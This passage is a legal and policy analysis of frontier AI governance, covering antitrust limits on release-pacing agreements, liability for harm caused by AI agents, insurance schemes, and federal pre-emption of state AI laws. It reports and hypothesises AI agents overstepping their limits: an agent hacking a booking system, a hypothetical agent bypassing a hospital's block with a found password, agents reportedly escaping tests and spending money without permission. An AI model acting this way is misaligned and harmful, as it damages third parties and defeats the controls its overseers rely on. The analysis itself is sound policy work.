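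In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first of three steps, ahead of industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. The order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators without losing much to its rivals, and the evaluators' findings could later show each developer whether the others were keeping an agreement. Coordination on pace is the step that would change the figures in the table, and the one most likely to raise antitrust problems.

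Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to release nothing for six months would closely resemble such an agreement. Each company could face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

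Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The government has also objected to agreements on the pace of technology. In 1969 it accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

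Developers can still cooperate in some ways. They can generally tell each other about security flaws, and they can ask Congress together for a law that slows everyone. They can probably agree on a common safety test too, because courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition. A promise not to release any model that fails the test is riskier. It would be easier to defend if an outside body set the pass mark, any developer could take the test, and the companies never discussed release dates. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators carries little risk because it doesn't limit what either company sells.

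The president's signature on the accord doesn't change this. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not excuse a price-fixing agreement, and the same reasoning would probably apply to a pact on releases. The companies could ask the Justice Department to state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants an antitrust defence. The government used it this way for medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

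Congress could settle the question with a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements that the Justice Department approves and reviews. The exemption should exclude agreements on prices and expire unless renewed, because developers allowed to agree on when to release models could also keep prices high and newcomers out.

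## Who should pay when a frontier model causes harm?

With or without an accord, developers would have a reason to be careful if they expected to pay for the harm their models cause. Liability law is meant to create that expectation without requiring lawmakers to decide in advance which safeguards a developer needs. But it works well only if the company responsible can pay.

### A break-in at a hospital

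An Australian man told his AI agent to book him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A hypothetical case with higher stakes shows what victims would have to prove.

A delivery company builds an agent on a model from Alder, the largest of the invented developers. An employee tells the agent to confirm a late order with a hospital and do whatever it takes. The hospital's computers block the agent, so it logs in with a password it finds online and corrupts a database. The hospital spends $5 million on repairs and loses $35 million in income. A patient dies because her ambulance has to go to a hospital farther away.

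The hospital and the patient's family can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person. They can sue the delivery company, but it may not have $40 million, so they also sue Alder.

| Theory | What the victims must prove | Alder's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Alder failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A careful developer would not have prevented it |
| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The model isn't a product, or the delivery company's changes caused the problem |
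| Strict liability | Alder's activity was abnormally dangerous, and the harm came from that danger | Courts have not put AI in this category |

Negligence is the usual starting point. American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care not to injure strangers physically, so the family can probably show that Alder owed the patient a duty. The hospital's lost income is harder to recover. Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, because one accident can cost thousands of businesses money. The hospital's claim for its $35 million might therefore depend on whether a corrupted database counts as damaged property.

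The victims must then show that Alder was careless. Suppose a $2 million monitor would have cut the yearly chance of a $40 million break-in from 10% to 2%. It would have prevented $3.2 million in expected harm a year, more than its price, so leaving it out looks careless. A real court wouldn't have these percentages, and the industry has few settled safety practices to compare Alder's with. Alder's published safety framework might help the victims if Alder skipped a precaution it had promised there.

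Causation depends on whether the missing precaution would probably have stopped the agent. That can be hard to prove, because Alder and the delivery company hold the logs, and rerunning the model proves little when it may respond differently to the same instruction. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes manage without this evidence. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A similar inference seems fair when an agent ignores a refused login. The inference would be much weaker after a biological attack, because the attacker might have learned the same method elsewhere.

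Alder might also say that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), thinks only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly claim surprise. There were also smaller warnings earlier. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent someone's money without permission.

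The employee's vague instruction probably wouldn't excuse Alder, because developers should expect vague instructions. The court would more likely divide responsibility among Alder, the delivery company and the employee. The case would be harder if a criminal had deliberately used the model against the hospital. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as the only legal cause, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has warned US senators that existing law won't do enough to deter malicious misuse. This matters a lot for catastrophic risk, since many of the worst scenarios involve a criminal or terrorist.

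Pearson (2026) would protect end users from negligence claims because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them. That protection seems reasonable for the employee, but extending it to the delivery company would be a mistake, because the company chose what the agent could access.

Alder can't simply blame the agent either. California's AB 316 rules out the defence that an AI acted autonomously, though companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability (Common Dreams, *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*). Contracts offer Alder more protection. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term could ultimately require the delivery company to pay, but it can't bind a hospital that never agreed to it.

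### Defective products and dangerous activities

In a product liability case, the victims would argue more about the model than about Alder's conduct. To prove that the design was faulty, they would have to show in many states that a safer one was feasible, such as a version that stops when a computer refuses it access. Proving that is often close to proving negligence. Alder would reply that the delivery company's instructions and software made the agent dangerous. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else made a substantial and unforeseeable change to the model.

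If the agent had instead escaped from one of Alder's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July, product liability would fit badly because Alder would not have sold anything. A negligence claim would fit better, since no customer would share the blame.

Under strict liability, Alder would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few uncommon activities, such as blasting, that are highly dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. DT Next's *Product liability* compares the rule to owning a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner is liable no matter how well they trained it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to treat AI this way under current law if they consider it socially useful.

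Legislatures could impose strict liability for harm caused by frontier models. The law professor Bryan Choi points out in the DT Next editorial that they did so for early aviation. Most states later dropped the rule as flying became safer and more common, so strict liability need not be permanent.

Hacking law is a possible fourth route, but it usually requires intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims with losses of at least $5,000 sue over intentional unauthorised access, and nobody at Alder intended such access. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

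Ohm's comparison points to a gap in the law. Employers normally pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the law treats a computer program as a tool. That stops a company from disowning its AI agent, as Dickinson Wright explains, though it also means victims may have to prove that the company itself was careless. The legal scholar Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay would let courts attribute intent to the people or companies behind an agent. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists their five factors for doing so, which include how far the agent went beyond its instructions and whether it kept pursuing its goal after meeting obstacles.

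### What courts have decided

The best-known American ruling came in May 2025. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI, and his mother sued. A federal judge let her product liability claims go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge was willing to treat the app as a product because the claims were about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

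Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The claim failed partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI fell short of reasonable care. Future plaintiffs will probably need evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.

By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has also sued, claiming that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the shooting. Her case is closer to catastrophic misuse because it involves a deliberate crime against a stranger.

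Two other suits arose from the agent break-ins. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, though it may struggle to show that it suffered a loss itself. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, which would work more like a licensing requirement than compensation.

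These cases are still a limited guide to how courts would handle catastrophic harm. The Character.AI ruling may help victims argue that a model is a product, but it came from a single trial judge at an early stage of the case, and it concerned a company's own customer. A catastrophe might involve a criminal user, thousands of victims who had never used the model, and damage larger than the developer's assets.

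### The argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can hold a developer negligent for skipping a precaution they recognise, but the most useful precaution might be one that only the developer could discover. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm regardless of the precautions it took, so it has a reason to look for better ones. It also has a reason to consider whether to train a risky model at all, a question courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

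The Future of Life Institute's model state bill would impose strict liability only on frontier developers and only for catastrophic harm. According to the organisation's summary, victims would not have to prove a defect. At the Senate hearing, Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

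One objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model brings the public $9 billion in benefits and an expected $5 billion in harm, while Alder earns $3 billion from it. Under strict liability, Alder would expect to lose $2 billion and would cancel the model, even though its benefits outweigh its harm. Weil's supporters can answer that most useful products benefit people who don't pay for them, and that governments can subsidise those benefits without making victims bear the cost of accidents. This answer seems right, but only if governments provide the subsidies.

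Others object to lawsuits in general. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) criticises proposals to let private, for-profit lawyers enforce AI laws, and argues that state officials can already prosecute fraud and deception. That is a good reason to bar private lawsuits over paperwork violations, but a much weaker reason to stop a hospital from suing when a model has ruined its database.

The most serious limit is that even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has.

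### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose Alder's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year. But if Alder can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and the other $400 million falls on strangers. A safeguard that removes the danger for $250 million a year would then be well worth it for the public but would lose money for Alder's shareholders.

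Weil proposes charging developers for the missing amount after smaller accidents, through punitive damages paid on top of compensation. Courts could award these damages even if nobody at the company acted maliciously.

Suppose the same weakness in Alder's model also creates a 2% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 million in damage. If a court would add $20 billion to what Alder owes for that accident, Alder's expected cost rises by 2% of $20 billion, which is the missing $400 million. Alder would then want to buy the $250 million safeguard.

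Someone has to estimate the 0.1%, which is difficult. If the true figure is 0.01%, the extra sum should be $2 billion. A court would be no better than an IVO at telling these two risks apart. The smaller accident must also provide evidence about the larger danger. An agent's break-in at a hospital might provide a lot of evidence about the risk of a devastating cyberattack but almost none about the risk from biological weapons.

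American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and Alder's would be 200 times. In 2007 it added that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. The damages Weil proposes are based on harm that hasn't happened to anyone, so they would be even harder to defend.

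They could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. A company that would owe $20 billion if outsiders learned of a $100 million accident has a strong incentive to hide it.

### Insurance, reserves and public money

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before anything goes wrong. Insurers that charged more for risky models would give developers a reason to make them safer, and could refuse to cover a company that skipped basic precautions. But Alder would need $500 billion of cover to close the whole gap, and the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held only about $700 billion in capital for every kind of risk in 2024. Requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban, which lawmakers should pass openly if they want one.

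Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude some AI liabilities from their policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025.

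Insurers can survive a large loss at one company, but they are more worried about one faulty model causing losses at thousands of customers on the same day. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, including Armilla, which began offering it through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These insurers mostly cover businesses against AI that performs badly, which is a much smaller risk.

Lawmakers could instead make Alder hold a reserve. This would guarantee that money was available after an accident and stop Alder from moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with no assets. But if Alder had to keep $100 billion in safe investments and could have earned 5 percentage points more elsewhere, the reserve would cost it $5 billion a year, ten times the expected loss. It would also leave $400 billion uncovered.

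That leaves the government as the insurer of last resort. The United States already has a version of this for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The operators' liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage.

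A similar scheme for AI could make Alder responsible for the first $100 billion and the government for the next $400 billion. The fair price for the government's part would be 0.1% of $400 billion, or $400 million a year. If the government charged Alder that much, rather than subsidising the risk by providing free cover, Alder would bear the full expected cost of its model and would save money by making it safer.

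Officials setting a yearly fee would have to guess the same probability that courts can't measure, but they could correct the fee as evidence improved, whereas a court would have to get the number right in one judgment. A fee also doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first, or on anyone surviving the larger one. It therefore seems more promising than the damages Weil proposes, although an industry with a few powerful companies would lobby hard to keep the fee low.

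### Proposals to widen liability

The September hearing and the agent break-ins led to two narrower bills in Congress. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. It would also cover operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, so courts would have to decide what counts as recklessness in software.

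Under the bill, the victims in the hospital case would no longer have to show that Alder wanted the break-in, but they would still have to argue about which safeguards were reasonable. The words "had reason to know" are useful because Alder couldn't escape liability just by declining to test its model's hacking skills.

A week later Rep. Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties, such as the hospital and the patient's family, to sue developers over harm their agents cause.

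| Proposal | When a developer would have to pay |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew or should have known that an agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent harms a third party, on easier terms than today |
| AI LEAD Act | Its system has a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken warranty |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its frontier model causes catastrophic harm, however careful it was |
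| Illinois SB 3444 | It acted intentionally or recklessly, or did not publish the required reports |

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is broader than the two agent bills because it covers harm from AI systems generally. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that a deployer could be liable in place of an insolvent developer. That gives victims a second source of money, but if Alder doesn't have billions, a hospital's delivery company probably doesn't either. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed if the victim sued afterwards. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set American AI back.

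Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, also called for AI liability rules in November.

### Protecting developers that meet a standard

Other proposals would reduce liability for developers that follow certain rules. OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect a developer from suits over "critical harms" if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives the main thresholds for these harms as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

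The hospital break-in is too small to qualify for the bill's protection, so Alder could still have to pay for it. But if Alder caused $500 billion in damage by being careless, though not reckless, it might owe nothing. Its expected cost from such a disaster would then fall from $100 million a year to almost zero. The bill would therefore remove liability for the accidents for which companies already pay too little.

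The arguments for a more limited shield are better. Juries can judge a safety decision too harshly once they know how it turned out. A developer may also avoid investigating a danger if its own tests could later be used to prove that it knew. Protecting companies that test thoroughly and report what they find would weaken that incentive. Sen. Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill is narrower than SB 3444 in one respect, because it covers only AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, and they remain responsible for their advice. It also gives no protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct, NBC News reported.

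Protection from liability doesn't have to be complete. Under Sen. Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a company certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied with the act, but opponents could rebut that presumption with evidence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Lawmakers could apply the same idea to negligence cases. A favourable assessment from an independent verification organisation would count as evidence that Alder had taken care, but victims could still show that the assessor had missed something or that Alder had hidden it.

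Any cap on damages should require more of developers than SB 3444 does. Nuclear operators got their cap in return for buying insurance and sharing the cost of one another's accidents. SB 3444 would give AI developers more protection than nuclear operators got, in return for publishing documents that California already requires from the largest developers.

### Europe's choice of product liability

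The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did, unless the company disproved the link. This would have made causation easier to prove without making companies liable for harm they had taken reasonable care to avoid. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

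The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the victim shows that it is likely. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

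In the hospital case, the patient's family could use these rules against Alder. The hospital could not, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It would have to rely on national law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have offered. The directive probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from one of Alder's own tests, since Alder would not have put that model on the market.

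The directive also stops member states from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical defective items. The old rules allowed caps of €70 million or more. The change helps victims of a large accident if the company responsible is rich. But the directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so a European court could order Alder to pay for a catastrophe and Alder could be unable to pay most of what it owes.

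## Should states or the federal government write the rules?

The only American laws in force for frontier developers come from states. Congress could override them, and the dispute is mostly about what it should replace them with and whether states could still adopt stricter rules.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Pre-emption is express when Congress writes into a statute which state laws must give way. It is implied when the statute has no such clause but a court finds that the two laws can't coexist. A court might find this because nobody could obey both laws, because the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or because federal regulation of the subject is so complete that it leaves states no room.

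Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. The federal minimum wage is a floor of $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. Federal law on medical devices is closer to a ceiling, because states generally can't add their own safety requirements.

States face some limits even when Congress has done nothing. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state can't favour its own businesses over those from elsewhere. California's SB 53 treats a developer in Texas like one in San Francisco, so it doesn't break this rule. Courts can still strike down such a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but this is hard to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other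 states.

A developer could similarly complain that California is regulating how companies train models in Texas. After the pork case, that complaint looks weak against a law on models sold in California. It would be much stronger if California tried to regulate a model that a Texas company trained and used only in Texas.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer groups and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. But the plan was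 obviously weak because it offered almost no federal rules in exchange for the state ones.

Republican leaders then failed to get pre-emption into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some funding from a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

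### What the president and the FTC can do

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and he is right. A president can use an executive order to send government lawyers to court, but the order is not itself a statute or a constitutional rule, and the lawyers need one that the state law violates.

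The broadband money gives the president more practical influence. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants if it states them clearly, and can leave some details to an agency. A president can't impose a condition that Congress didn't authorise, so a state that lost money could sue. But the state might prefer to change its AI law rather than wait years for its broadband funding.

The executive order also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, in which it argued that federal law impliedly pre-empts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

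EPIC's reply is right about a policy statement, which only announces how an agency interprets the law. Courts interpret statutes for themselves, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's for decades. The FTC can issue binding rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and a valid federal rule overrides a conflicting state law. But the FTC would have to follow a slow procedure and identify a real conflict. SB 53 doesn't seem to create one, because a developer that truthfully publishes its safety tests isn't deceiving anyone.

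### Pressure on Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was not a frontier law, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

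The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they weren't the only cause. Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it in August 2025, months before the executive order.

The federal government's role in Utah is clearer. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also included a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

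The letter had no legal force, and a Republican legislature could have ignored it. Fiefia doesn't seem to have suffered for defying the White House, since in June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. (Primaries turn on many things, so this is only weak evidence of what Republican voters think about AI.)

### The June draft

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have set federal rules and, in exchange, pre-empted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not have displaced state laws on how people use them. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to displace a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content.

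Trahan's office described the draft as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would raise leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to national standards. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, a condition the state laws don't have. Birch, the invented developer that earned $20 million last year, would probably have lost its basic state duties without gaining any federal ones.

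On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the pre-emption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that the draft would be harmful overall.

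### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause before they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this change won over Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had criticised the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all connected with catastrophic risk: disclosure to the public or the state, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence law. They could also regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set terms for the AI that state governments buy. California, for example, might use its purchasing terms to require audits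 from any developer that wants to sell AI to the state.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The text is less clear, because "new" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or only those that states adopt after the bill passes. On the second reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, which favours the first reading, but Congress should clarify what "new" means before a court has to.

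A larger problem is that section 9 blocks some state rules even for developers who have no duties under the bill. The bill text in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, but the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Below that threshold, states couldn't impose reporting or audit rules for catastrophic risk, even though the bill would impose no duties of its own. Congress could fix this by shielding developers from state rules only if the bill regulates them.

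The June pre-emption would have expired after three years, but section 9 lasts until Congress repeals it. Keith reports that when Fiefia criticised pre-emption in December, he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to section 9.

In return, state attorneys general would get some power to enforce the federal law. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for the same penalties the US Attorney General could seek. But a federal lawsuit would block or suspend a state's lawsuit over the same violations. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on those violations, so a lenient federal settlement could end the state's case too.

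### One state law under both versions

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary, under which section 9 would set a federal minimum. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month.

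Suppose a state passes a law with six duties, most of them stricter than the FRONTIER Act's.

| State duty | Closest federal duty | Section 9 as introduced | With a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 24 hours | 72 hours | Displaced | Survives |
| Publish a safety framework if a model used over 10^25 operations | Only large developers with a model over 10^26 | Displaced | Probably survives |
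| Have an outside audit every six months | Every year | Displaced | Survives |
| Publish a report on each model within 30 days after release | By the release date | Displaced | Displaced |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | None | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Publish a child-safety plan for chatbots | None | Survives | Survives |

If Alder, the largest invented developer, discovered at 9 a.m. on Monday that a model had escaped, the state would require a report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Under section 9 as introduced, Alder could ignore that deadline and report to the federal government by Thursday. If the federal law were only a floor, Alder would have to meet both deadlines. Cedar's model used 8 × 10^25 operations, so the state could make Cedar publish a framework only if the federal law were a floor.

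The fifth duty has the oddest result. Section 9 covers disclosure, audits and incident reports but not release decisions, so a state could probably still ban a dangerous release. Yet it couldn't require the developer to publish the tests that would help show whether the model was dangerous. A developer might argue for implied pre-emption of the ban because Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop releases. But section 8 makes that power exclusive only among federal officials, which weakens the argument.

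Under a federal floor, courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone. Its law would be stricter than the federal rule on timing and weaker on scope. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might strike down the faster deadline along with the narrow definition. On a December panel with Fiefia, Butler suggested a simpler approach, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts in the usual way. A company that could obey both laws would then have to do so.

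### What a single rulebook would save

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. If adoption rose by a quarter as much as he assumes, and the extra revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $180 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

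Even if correct, the estimate would be weak evidence about section 9, because it covers state AI laws in general and section 9 is aimed at only three. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. A bank deciding whether to use Claude may worry about state rules on lending decisions, but it has much less reason to care whether Anthropic must report an escaped model within three days or 15.

Frontier developers could also bear the direct cost of a "patchwork" of state laws more easily than the term suggests. Suppose Alder needs ten extra employees for each state's frontier law, at $400,000 each. Three states would cost it $12 million a year, about 0.13% of its $9 billion revenue. Fifty would cost $200 million, or 2.2%. States also don't always write new definitions, since New York copied most of California's.

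CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about conflicting rules. He cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard. That worry is reasonable for AI laws in general, but the thresholds in the frontier laws already exempt nearly all small businesses.

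A more basic argument for federal rules is that Alder can't easily train a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. People in Ohio would then live under choices made by California legislators they can't vote out. Federal officials also have classified intelligence and their own model testers, which states lack. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep subjects such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

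Section 9 draws a similar line. Fiefia's own bill crossed it, but Congress hadn't acted, and he calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The states' experiments have barely started, though. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, so a federal ceiling passed in 2027 could end the requirement before anyone learned whether the audits worked. A federal floor would let Illinois keep it, and a shared federal incident report could still cut some of the duplicate paperwork.

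### After the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The result makes a federal ceiling unlikely. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat, accepts pre-emption in principle but would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting a bill that would set a federal floor for testing, audits and disclosure.

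A floor won't pass easily either. Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and President Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, or about 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. Trump might accept a floor as part of a larger bargain, but it is hard to reconcile with the minimally burdensome standard his White House asked for in March. Trahan may also lack Obernolte's support.

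On the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any federal action would be comprehensive. While Congress is deadlocked, the state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down. The Justice Department's task force can keep suing, but it will meet more opposition because Democrats also won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

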